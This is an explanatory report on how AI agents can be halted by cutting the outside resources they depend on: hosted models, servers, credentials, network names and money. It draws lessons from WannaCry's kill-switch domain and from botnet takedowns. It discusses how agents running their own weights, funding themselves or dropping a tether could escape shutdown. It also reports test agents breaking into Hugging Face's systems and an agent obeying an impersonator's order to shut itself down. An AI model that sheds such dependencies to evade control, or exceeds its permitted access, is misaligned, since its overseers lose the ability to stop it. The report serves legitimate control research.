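# External dependencies as shutdown points for autonomous AI agents

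## What an AI agent needs from outside, and how cutting it can stop the agent

An AI agent is a program in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Like most software on the internet, it keeps running only while other people supply what it needs, such as computers, a network connection and money to pay the bills. Each thing it needs from others is an external dependency. If a person or organisation can halt the agent by cutting off that supply, the dependency is also a shutdown point.

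Most shutdown points work whether or not the agent cooperates, which is why they interest people who study the control of AI. But they are not permanent. For example, an agent that has its own copy of a model no longer needs a company to run one for it, so that company can no longer turn it off.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in text and plans. The harness is the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and feeds back the results. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services. Together they repeat a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome.

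A model cannot act in the world by itself. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of an email. The model outputs a request to send one, but nothing is sent unless the program that controls the email account acts on the request. That program is conventional software, so someone can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, regardless of what the model outputs next.

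### One agent at work

In an invented but ordinary case, a wholesale firm runs an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. Each evening an employee leaves written instructions to match the new invoices against deliveries, pay those that agree, and write to the suppliers about the rest. The agent's program runs on a server that the firm rents from a cloud company. The program sends the instructions to a model on another company's computers, which replies with a request to open the accounting system. The program looks up the accounting service's internet address, connects, and presents an access key. Later it pays a supplier from an account that the firm has funded. The agent needs several of these things again on almost every turn of its loop, so cutting one off tends to affect it soon.

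The model is the most conspicuous of these dependencies. The firm uses a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and is available only over the internet, so the provider can refuse service. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it without the developer. If the provider of a hosted model closes the firm's account, the invoice agent stalls at its next planning step, though Perez notes that instructions the model has already issued may still go through. If the provider withdraws the model itself, every customer loses it. This happened on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

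The agent's program and the model usually run on servers owned by different firms. Stopping the program's server is easy. The cloud company DigitalOcean, for example, lets a customer delete an agent with a single request or from a control panel. According to Perez, the weakness of this method is that someone can start the program again elsewhere. A utility or data centre controls the electricity supply to the servers. Cutting the power stops the machines at once, but it also stops whatever other customers were running on them and may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

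A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right to use a service, and the issuer can revoke it. If the invoice agent has its own key, revoking it is quick and doesn't disrupt anyone else. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends disabling the agent's key on the provider's platform. It also describes a broker program that grants access on demand without ever showing the agent the credential. Commercial products now let operators choose how much to shut down. With one from the software company MuleSoft, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

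Revocation has gaps, however. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's active session from removing its identity. After a session ends, the agent's registration and other systems' trust in it may survive and be reused, whereas removing the identity also invalidates every credential attached to it. An agent may also have passed some of its authority to sub-agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports an observation that stopping the agent may then require action against each one. Reid and colleagues add that when no central provider manages a credential, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid. Current systems work around this by using credentials that expire quickly, but these are poorly suited to long-running agents.

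The firm, its cloud company and the network operators between them can also cut the agent's connection, which can be the fastest way to stop it. The chip maker Nvidia says its Sentry hardware design, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Cutting off a whole network is just as abrupt, but it also disconnects everyone else on that network.

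Cutting off an agent's money stops it more slowly. A bank can decline the agent's next payment immediately, but a server that the firm has paid for until the end of the month will keep running until then. Payment companies have begun to treat agents as a separate kind of customer. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer each recognise that an agent made the purchase. In principle, an issuer could then refuse the agent's purchases without blocking the cardholder's own.

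The remaining dependency is instructions from people. An agent that needs a new task each evening stops when nobody writes one, and a harness can hold certain actions until a person approves them. Telling a running agent to stop is a weaker control because, according to Perez, an instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs". An agent may also obey someone who has no authority over it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because it was told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

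None of these cuts can reverse a payment or recall an email already sent. Some do not stop the task, because an agent that loses one tool may retry or find another that does the same job.

### How a name becomes an address, and what a sinkhole does with it

Computers on the internet find one another by number. The number is an IP address, and because people remember words better, the domain name system (DNS) translates names into numbers. ICANN's *Understanding the Internet's Root Server System* (2022), from the organisation that coordinates the system, follows a laptop looking for ICANN's own website, whose name ends in .org:

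1. The laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks names up on behalf of others.
2. The resolver queries a root server. Root servers hold information only about the last part of a name, so the answer is a referral to the servers for .org.
3. The resolver queries a .org server, which refers it to the name server for ICANN's own domain.
4. The resolver queries that name server, which has the full entry and returns the address, 192.0.43.7.
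5. The resolver passes the address to the laptop, and the laptop connects.

Step 3 matters most for stopping something. The organisation that runs .org or .com, called a registry, keeps a list of the name servers for each domain under it. The resolver receives that list, as ICANN's *Brief Overview of the Root Server System* (2020) explains for .com. If the registry replaces a domain's entry, later lookups go wherever the new entry points, and the registry does not need the original website owner's consent. The change does not take effect everywhere at once, because resolvers store earlier answers for a while, as ISC's *Why Most People Haven't Heard of the DNS Root Server System* describes.

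Defenders can redirect malware's traffic to a server they run, called a sinkhole, usually by changing a DNS entry. The malware looks up the same domain name as before but receives the sinkhole's address, so it connects to a machine that sends it no commands. A company that changes the answers of its own DNS resolver protects only its own computers. A change at the domain registry works across the internet, but it also cuts off any legitimate service that shares the domain name. A DNS sinkhole can catch only software that looks up a domain name.

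Defenders developed these methods largely against botnets. A botnet is a set of infected computers that one party controls remotely. NIST's glossary entry *Botnet* derives the word from "robot" and "network". Command and control is the channel through which the infected computers receive orders, though ICANN uses the term for the computer that issues them. When defenders sinkhole a botnet's command and control, the malware stays on every infected machine but receives no new orders. Other malware has depended on domain names in more unusual ways. The next section covers the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, which a single domain name disrupted.

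AI agents are only partly comparable to botnets. A botnet's owner decides what to do elsewhere and sends the malware instructions, while the invoice agent depends on a model provider for its reasoning at every step, delivered over the network. Cutting off a hosted model therefore takes more away from an agent than a sinkhole takes from most malware. If the agent has its own copy of a model, the reasoning happens on the same machines as the rest of the program, so there is no outside model connection to cut.

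### Three agents and the shutdown points they leave

The table below compares the invoice agent with two others. One uses an open-weight model on a server its owner rents. The other is a self-sufficient agent, which can obtain its own computers, money, network access and copy of the model.

| What the agent needs | Agent on a hosted model | Agent with an open-weight model on a rented server | Agent that obtains its own servers |
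|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider can refuse service | No provider to refuse; the agent has a copy | No provider to refuse; copies may exist on many machines |
| Computers | The owner or cloud company can delete the program's server, but a restart elsewhere is easy | The owner or cloud company can delete the server and the model copy on it | Each host can delete its own machine; halting the agent takes all of them |
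| Credentials | The owner and each outside service can revoke them | The same | Each service can revoke those it recognises; the owner may have no list of them |
| Network and names | The cloud company, network operators and registries | The same | The same kinds of company, but many of them and perhaps in several countries |
| Money | The owner, the bank or the card issuer | The same | No owner to stop paying; payment firms only where the money passes through them |
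| Instructions | The owner can withhold tasks or approval | The same, if the owner has set the agent up to wait for them | Possibly nobody |

Moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one removes only one external dependency, but an important one. The provider of a hosted model handles every planning step, so it has a chance to notice misuse and the power to end it. But an agent that gives up the hosted model depends more on hardware. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, points out that an agent on a hosted model can run from a consumer laptop with an internet connection, whereas one that runs its own weights needs the computing power on its own machine. For a large model, that means expensive, specialised processors, which makes the cloud company that rents them out a better shutdown point than it was before.

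The self-sufficient agent still needs all six things, and somebody still owns each machine it runs on and could switch that machine off. But no single party could stop the agent alone. Reid and colleagues call the extreme case rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, and no party can stop them all. The section on tests covers whether current agents can do this.

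Some people want to build agents of this kind for ordinary commercial reasons. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that cloud providers require human payment methods. It proposes a market in which agents bid for computing power from their own cryptocurrency wallets and pay for it with what they earn, so that they can maintain themselves "without human financial intermediation". The market is only a proposal, but it shows that engineers can see a shutdown point as an inconvenience to remove.

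### What happens when contact is lost

A system that fails closed stops when it loses contact with the outside, while one that fails open carries on. Chemical plants commonly fail closed. Perez describes safety systems in which a loss of power or signal drives the process toward a safe state, so no command has to reach the plant.

An agent on a hosted model fails closed by default, because it cannot plan its next step without the model. An agent that carries its own model can continue its last task if its owner's control server disappears, so it fails open unless its builders arrange otherwise. They can give it a lease, a permission that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it. A later section covers such designs.

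A system that fails closed stops for a broken cable just as it stops for an emergency, and some work is dangerous to interrupt. Perez's chemical plant must shut down in a set order, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release of hazardous material that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Interrupting an agent partway through a batch of invoices is less serious, but an agent that controls equipment could present the same problem as the plant. The stopping mechanism can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers, and they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

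### Having a stop and using it

A shutdown point is useless if nobody realises it is time to use it. Perez's starkest example is an escalator accident. Before dawn on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator, with the same stop button, trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

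Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, with two language models from different laboratories coding each one, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent. That figure covers AI systems of every kind and includes harms that nobody could have interrupted, so it is weak evidence of how often an available shutdown point went unused. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and mostly technical capacity in cases of physical harms and agentic systems.

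The problem of noticing has already proved serious with agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (see the section on this incident below). OpenAI could have halted the tests at any time. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen related behaviour in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not recognise the significance of those observations.

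For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means the human decision fails closed, so responders stop the run when they are unsure, whereas previously they let it continue. Thirty minutes is still a long time given how fast an agent works, and the company says it is building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

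Faster detection helps only while the agent still depends on something that can be cut off. Many agents now depend on a hosted model because the strongest models are available only that way, and on their owner's money because they have none of their own. Nobody chose these dependencies as safety measures, and technical progress may make each of them unnecessary. An engineer could still keep one. A tether is an external dependency kept on purpose so that the agent can be halted, such as a required permission from a server that the agent does not control. Unlike a shortage of processors, a tether stops working if the agent or anyone with access to its software removes it. It is an open question whether a dependency that is no longer technically necessary can be kept on purpose, and if so, who would keep it and what pressure they would face to remove it.

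## WannaCry and the domain name that stopped it

On Friday, May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers around the world. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them, in this case $300 in bitcoin. It was also a worm, so it could copy itself to other machines without anyone opening an attachment. That afternoon a British researcher registered a domain name he had found in its code, and most new copies then shut down as soon as they ran.

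WannaCry spread through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Microsoft (2017) had released a fix on March 14, two months before the outbreak, so the worm could infect only computers without the fix. The code that exploited the flaw reportedly came from the US National Security Agency, whose hacking tools had leaked. In December the US government blamed North Korea for the attack.

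The usual estimate of the worm's reach is more than 200,000 computers. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed the researcher, estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the domain went live and reached another two to three million afterwards without encrypting them. These numbers are rough because the company could count only the internet addresses that contacted its server, about 727,000 in two weeks, and thousands of office computers can share one address.

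### The damage to the health service

The worm badly disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) in England, although the NHS was not a specific target. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and related services. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but were still disrupted, for example because they shut down their email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices.

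Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for possible cancer cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom. The NHS had not calculated the cost of the disruption when the auditors reported.

Every infected NHS organisation had Windows machines without the fix. Most of these machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available, and the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts about it in March and April.

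### How Hutchins found the switch

The researcher was Marcus Hutchins, then 22, who published his account the next day as *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) under the pseudonym MalwareTech. At about 2:30 pm, he found reports of NHS systems failing across the country. He obtained a copy of the malware, ran it on a test machine and saw it look up an unregistered domain name. He registered the name, which cost $10.69 according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*.

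He routinely registered such domains, several thousand of them in the previous year, because an unregistered name in malware is often its command and control address. Whoever owns the name can point it at a sinkhole and count the infected machines, and can sometimes take control of them.

The registration took effect before anyone understood what it had done. An analyst at another company asked Hutchins for his sample and could not get it to do anything. At about 6:20 pm, Hutchins asked a colleague to check the code, and the colleague at first said that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. TechCrunch, which interviewed both men in 2019, reports that they spent about 45 minutes studying a short fragment of code and were unsure for part of that time whether to keep the domain up.

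Hutchins settled the matter with an experiment. He ran the malware with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. Then he changed a setting on the test machine so that it could not reach the domain, ran the malware again, and it encrypted the machine. The logic was as follows:

1. The worm puts a copy of itself on a new computer and starts it.
2. The copy tries to connect to one fixed domain name.
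3. If a server answers, the copy exits.
4. If the connection fails, the copy installs itself, encrypts the computer's files and looks for other computers to infect.

The domain did not exist until that afternoon, so step 2 always failed on an ordinary computer. After the registration, the step succeeded on any computer that could reach the sinkhole. But each copy checked the domain only when it started, so copies that were already encrypting files continued.

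### A switch that failed open

WannaCry failed open, meaning that it kept running unless it could reach Hutchins's server. The server therefore protected only the computers that could contact it, and some ordinary security measures blocked that contact. A system that fails closed, by contrast, stops when it loses contact with the server it depends on.

Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, a server that connects to the internet for other computers. WannaCry's domain check tried to connect directly instead of using the proxy. Stevens (2017), in *Quickpost*, tested this on a network with a proxy and no direct internet connection, and the malware infected the machine. When he altered the sample to use the proxy, it reached the domain and stopped.

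Blocking the domain was a worse problem, because administrators routinely block any domain that malware is known to contact. Blocking this one removed the protection, and Microsoft told administrators in capital letters not to do it. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked it for a time anyway. Disconnecting a whole network from the internet, another standard response to a worm, also removed the protection if a copy was already inside.

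WannaCry did not check who answered at the domain, so an organisation could stop it by adding an entry to its own DNS that pointed the name to one of its own servers. In Britain, Get Safe Online's *Ransomware WannaCry guidance for enterprise administrators* confirmed that any server able to accept a web connection would work.

### Keeping the domain online

If the sinkhole went down, new copies of the worm would start encrypting again. By about eight on Saturday morning, Mirai, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices, was flooding the sinkhole with junk traffic. Jamie Hankins, the colleague who had helped Hutchins read the code, told TechCrunch that Mirai's operators disliked his team for tracking them in public. The two men kept the sinkhole up by renting more servers as the traffic grew.

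Other threats came from people who misunderstood the domain. Police seized two of the team's servers from a French data centre, apparently because they believed the domain was spreading WannaCry. Someone also tried to steal the domain name, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch*.

Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days. On May 16 the pair moved the domain to Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of traffic. As of mid-2019, the domain had not gone down since the move, and Cloudflare was still receiving a few requests a year from people who thought the domain was the source of the infection and wanted it taken down.

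### Why the check existed

WannaCry's makers have never explained the check. One theory is that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. The other is that they wanted to frustrate researchers, who study malware in isolated test systems called sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer every domain lookup, even for names that do not exist. A program can therefore test for such a sandbox by looking up an unregistered domain, and if it gets an answer, exit before researchers see what it does.

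Hutchins preferred the sandbox theory and called the check badly thought out. He pointed to Necurs, earlier malware that looks up five random domain names and exits if they all return the same address. Registering one name would not have made Necurs exit. WannaCry relied on a single fixed name, so once he owned it, every copy that reached his server exited as if it were in a sandbox.

Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither the kill switch theory nor the sandbox theory satisfactory. Researchers register unknown malware domains so routinely that the makers should have expected someone to take this one quickly, and there were much better ways to build either a kill switch or a sandbox test. Carelessness would explain some of this. According to an interview with Hutchins on the podcast Darknet Diaries, WannaCry may have escaped before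 it was finished, and its makers had no way to tell which victims had paid. The sandbox theory still seems more likely, which would mean the domain was not intended as a kill switch.

### Copies without the switch

Hutchins warned in his first account that someone could remove the check and try again. On May 14 the researcher Matt Suiche received a new version that looked up a different domain (msuiche, *WannaCry*, 2017). He registered that domain, and about 10,000 machines in 76 countries soon contacted it. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) records a third domain, registered the next day.

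A copy with no working check also surfaced on May 14. Its file-encrypting component was damaged, so it could spread but could not lock files for ransom. At the time, nobody had found it on a victim's computer.

By the end of 2018 it was the most common version in circulation. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's 2019 study for the security company Sophos, examined 5.1 million cases over three months in which the company's software blocked WannaCry. The original file accounted for only 40 of them, and more than 12,000 altered versions accounted for the rest. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of these versions, which made up nearly 98 per cent of the cases. In every one, the check no longer worked and the encryption component was corrupt.

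Both defects helped these versions last. Without the check, they kept spreading where the original would have stopped, and because they encrypted nothing, few people noticed them. They were fairly harmless only by luck. If whoever disabled the check had left the encryption intact, registering a domain would not have stopped the resulting ransomware.

### What the registration left undone

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*, said that registering the domain had prevented more than 100,000 infections in the first days, but warned that it would not repair existing infections. Registering the domain did not recover any files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

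Registering the domain also did not fix the flaw in Windows. By December the sinkhole had received about 900 million contacts, according to a second post from the company, also titled *WannaCry* (Kryptos Logic, 2017). A single machine could account for many of these contacts, but most of them meant that the worm had again broken into a computer and started a copy of itself, which then exited.

The switch may have slowed the repairs. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation that had no infections until May 18. A week later it had produced almost 150,000 contacts, which Kryptos Logic guessed came from at least 15,000 machines. Since no files were being encrypted, the organisation's staff may not have known anything was wrong. Installing Microsoft's update was the lasting fix, but a machine infected before the update would still try to infect others.

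### NotPetya's local file

In late June 2017 another worm, NotPetya, spread through the same Windows flaw, among other routes. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. Like WannaCry, it had a check that could stop it, but the check looked for a particular file on the computer's own disk. Creating the file in advance protected only that computer, and there was no domain anyone could register to stop NotPetya everywhere at once.

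Kryptos Logic lists losses of about $300 million at the courier FedEx, $200 million to $300 million at the shipping line Maersk, and $135 million in revenue at the drug company Merck. A remote switch might not have saved them, because most of the damage came quickly and a domain registered that evening might have been too late. Unlike a domain, a local file works without a network connection, and an attacker cannot flood it with traffic.

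### How far the lesson carries

WannaCry shows that an external dependency shared by every copy of a program can be a powerful shutdown point. Hutchins had no access to the infected computers and no permission from their owners, yet he stopped most new copies within hours of hearing about the outbreak.

It is harder to establish how much harm he prevented. Kryptos Logic put the potential cost at tens of billions of dollars, but it ran the switch and sells security services. The National Audit Office gives more modest evidence of the switch's effect. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions, which NHS England believes is partly because the worm reached them earlier in the day, before the switch was on.

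One case cannot show how often such an opportunity will arise. In 2019, when Microsoft patched BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit, Hankins told TechCrunch, "We're not getting a kill switch this time."

A deliberately designed shutdown point could avoid several of WannaCry's faults. A program that stops when it loses contact with its control server would halt if attackers flooded that server, whereas flooding Hutchins's sinkhole threatened to reactivate the worm. The program could also verify who is ordering it to stop. WannaCry accepted the signal from whoever owned the domain. That helped its opponents, but the operator of a useful AI agent would not want a stranger to be able to shut the agent down.

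Stopping people from removing the check is harder. WannaCry received no orders, computing power or anything else it needed from the domain, so it could run without the check, and someone had deleted the check within two days. An agent that runs on a hosted model cannot drop its provider so easily. But a tether added to an agent that could run without it could be removed much as WannaCry's check was.

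## How botnets were taken down, and which came back

WannaCry depended on a single domain name, which one person could buy. Botnet operators had begun to avoid that weakness almost ten years earlier.

In late 2008, authorities shut down the control servers of Srizbi, a large botnet that sent spam. The security company FireEye then registered the domain names that the operators could have used to reach the infected machines again. After about two weeks, FireEye could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control. This account comes from *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's study of a much larger effort that began soon afterwards, written for the US Department of Homeland Security.

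### Conficker and its generated names

The Conficker worm began spreading on November 21, 2008, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. Older botnets got their orders by looking up a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had become good at blocking. Conficker used a domain generation algorithm, which computed a new list of domain names every day. Every infected machine computed the same list. The worm's author could compute it too and needed to register only one of the names to send the machines new code, so defenders had to block all of them.

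The first version of the Conficker worm generated 250 domain names a day under five endings, such as .com and .org. A second version, released in late December, added three more endings, including China's .cn. Every infected machine carried the algorithm, so researchers could extract it and work out the upcoming names in advance. Some of them registered names one by one at their own expense. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked the company that ran .biz for help, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, agreed to waive its fees. ICANN said it had never received such a request.

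Three companies ran all five of the original domain endings, so at first only a few organisations had to agree. The Chinese registry joined more readily than the defenders had expected. On February 12 the volunteers announced themselves as the Conficker Working Group. By then they had registered every domain name Conficker would generate for the next ten days, and they pointed these at sinkholes.

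Conficker's author responded within weeks with a new version, Conficker C. From April 1, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to countries. Each infected machine would try only 500 of the names, so if the author registered one, about one machine in a hundred would look it up that day. The author could reach more machines by registering more names or waiting longer, but the defenders had to block all 50,000 names each day.

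The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries. Some said they would need a court order to block a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked every name. In March, however, it had missed two names from the older, shorter lists. In all, nearly a million machines upgraded to Conficker C.

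Conficker C could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, without a domain name. A week after April 1, the author used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some members of the group came to believe the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep them busy.

The group detected no further activity by the author, whom nobody has publicly identified. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought they had kept the author from controlling the botnet. But they were judging their own work, and according to the study, publicity may have scared the author off.

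The group was much less successful at cleaning infected machines. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still had the early versions of the worm and were checking for commands, so the group had to keep blocking tens of thousands of domain names a day, with no end date. Some country registries said they would stop helping, partly because of the cost.

### Why defenders could not give orders of their own

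Millions of machines were contacting the group's sinkholes, but the group could not simply order them to delete the worm. Conficker's author had used cryptography to prevent anyone who registered one of the domains from taking over the botnet. The standard way to do this is to sign commands:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes into every copy of the malware.
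2. To issue a command, the operator uses the private key to compute a signature, a number that depends on the exact content of the command.
3. The infected machine uses the public key to check the signature, and ignores the command if the two do not match.

Defenders can extract the public key from any infected machine, but it can only check signatures, not produce them, so they cannot use it to give the bots orders.

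When a botnet accepts only signed commands, defenders who take over its address can block its operators' commands. They cannot send their own unless they have the private key or find a flaw in how the malware checks signatures.

Software companies also sign their updates so that an intruder cannot send customers a false one. The owner of an AI agent could sign its stop commands in the same way. But if the owner lost the key or refused to use it, nobody else could stop the agent with a command.

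### Necurs and six million predicted names

By 2020, defenders no longer had to improvise when a botnet generated its own domain names. The Necurs botnet spread banking malware and ransomware for other criminals. It had infected more than nine million computers since 2012, according to Microsoft figures quoted by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malware and notifies victims.

Microsoft analysed the algorithm that the Necurs botnet used to generate domain names and predicted more than six million names it would generate over 25 months, an average of about 8,000 a day. On March 5, 2020, a federal court in New York let the company take control of the botnet's infrastructure in the United States. Elsewhere, Microsoft had to report the names to registries and rely on them to do the blocking. It worked with partners in 35 countries, according to Goldstein Report's *Microsoft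 and Partners Disrupt World's Largest Online Criminal Network*.

Conficker had by then led ICANN to set up a formal process for waiving fees. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Has The Sun Set On The Necurs Botnet?* (2020) describes another standing arrangement, the foundation's own Registrar of Last Resort, which helped deal with the millions of domain names.

The blocking had two limits. The predictions ran out after 25 months, around April 2022. After that, any machine still infected would look up unblocked names unless someone extended the list. Necurs also had a peer-to-peer channel that let infected machines communicate directly, which helped it resist takedowns, according to SecurityWeek's *Necurs Botnet Takedown*.

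### Gameover Zeus and Sality, which had no central server

Gameover Zeus, which appeared in 2011, relied on a peer-to-peer channel from the start. It stole banking passwords, which its operators used to redirect wire transfers. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that the malware infected 500,000 to a million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses.

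Earlier versions of Zeus took commands from a central server, which investigators could seize. In Gameover Zeus, infected machines passed commands to one another. Virus Bulletin's *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?* (2014) explains that this hid the operators' infrastructure and made a takedown much harder. But each machine still needed a list of other machines to contact. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) says that defenders disrupted the botnet by manipulating these lists.

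A federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the US government to redirect the infected machines' requests to substitute servers. Police in more than ten countries took part, along with about fifteen companies and other organisations. By July 2014, nearly all the active infected machines were communicating only with these servers, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected machines had fallen by only 31 per cent, however, so the operators had lost control of the botnet long before most owners had cleaned their computers.

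In a separate action, investigators seized servers used by Cryptolocker, a type of ransomware that Gameover Zeus helped to spread. Without them, Cryptolocker could not encrypt newly infected computers. It therefore failed closed, unlike WannaCry, which kept running when it could not reach the domain it checked.

The 2026 takedown most relevant to shutdown points was Sality's, on August 31. The botnet had operated since 2003 and had no central server to seize. Only about 15,000 infected machines remained. At its peak it had as many as a million, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Other takedowns that year involved more machines or more recent attacks. In March the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets that had compromised more than three million internet-connected devices, as Cybersecurity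 Dive reports. In November US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, according to Phillips's *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (2026).

Sality's operator signed the programs sent to infected machines, so defenders could not send a removal program. But the infected machines did not check the identity of other machines in the network, so the security company CrowdStrike was able to join it and replace their contacts with its own sinkholes, which passed on no orders. The operator could not easily fix this weakness because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and an improved version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

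Police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also seized or otherwise acted against domains from which the machines could have fetched new malware. A CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Police announced no arrests, and the operator may try to rebuild. Malware that Sality had already installed is still active, and the main program it has installed in recent years redirects cryptocurrency payments to the operator.

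### Emotet's removal and return

Emotet did come back, after a more thorough takedown than any of these. Its operators broke into computers through email attachments and sold access to other criminals. The operators ran several hundred servers around the world, according to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) from Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of these servers.

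Police used Emotet's servers to reach the infected machines, of which investigators had identified about 1.6 million. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected machines downloaded this file during a regular Emotet update. It cut them off from the operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

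On April 25 an uninstaller from the German federal police removed Emotet from the remaining infected machines. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts their number at roughly one million, whereas TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a police figure of more than 50,000 machines redirected to police servers.

Police also seized the Emotet operators' backups, and a participant in the takedown predicted that recovery would be very hard, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. But on November 15, 2021, Duncan found new emails spreading the malware (*Emotet Returns*, 2021). Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it had already infected, as The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports. TrickBot had also survived a takedown,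 and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims since that takedown.

Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attributed Emotet's return largely to the operators of the Conti ransomware, who had relied on Emotet for access to victims and wanted their supplier back. In early 2022 Trend Micro found a significant number of new infections, a large share of them in Japan.

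The police had taken the servers, the backups and most of the infected machines. But people who could rebuild the botnet were still at work, and another gang could supply the first infected computers. In 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot, another botnet that spread ransomware, and removed the malware from its victims' machines. According to the US Department of Justice, Qakbot's alleged leader continued the attacks by other methods. Both takedowns removed a means of attack that the criminals could replace.

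### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX malware gives an intruder remote control of a computer. US prosecutors say the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop one version of it. A variant that spread through USB drives had a basic weakness, because every known copy contacted the same IP address. In September 2023, after the operators had lost control of that address, Aimé and Meslay took it over for Sekoia, a French security company (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). The takeover cost $7, according to The Record.

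The researchers had expected a few thousand victims, but between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted their server every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. PlugX did not verify who was sending it commands, so anyone who obtained the server's address or could intercept the traffic could control the infected machines. This made the malware easy to remove, but it also meant that the next buyer of the address could take control of the machines.

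PlugX had a command that made it delete itself. Security Affairs reports that Sekoia could have sent this command to every infected machine that contacted it, but left the decision to national authorities because of the legal risks. French police and the Paris prosecutor's office then led an international operation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the malware and ten did so. The campaign sent removal commands to 5,539 IP addresses.

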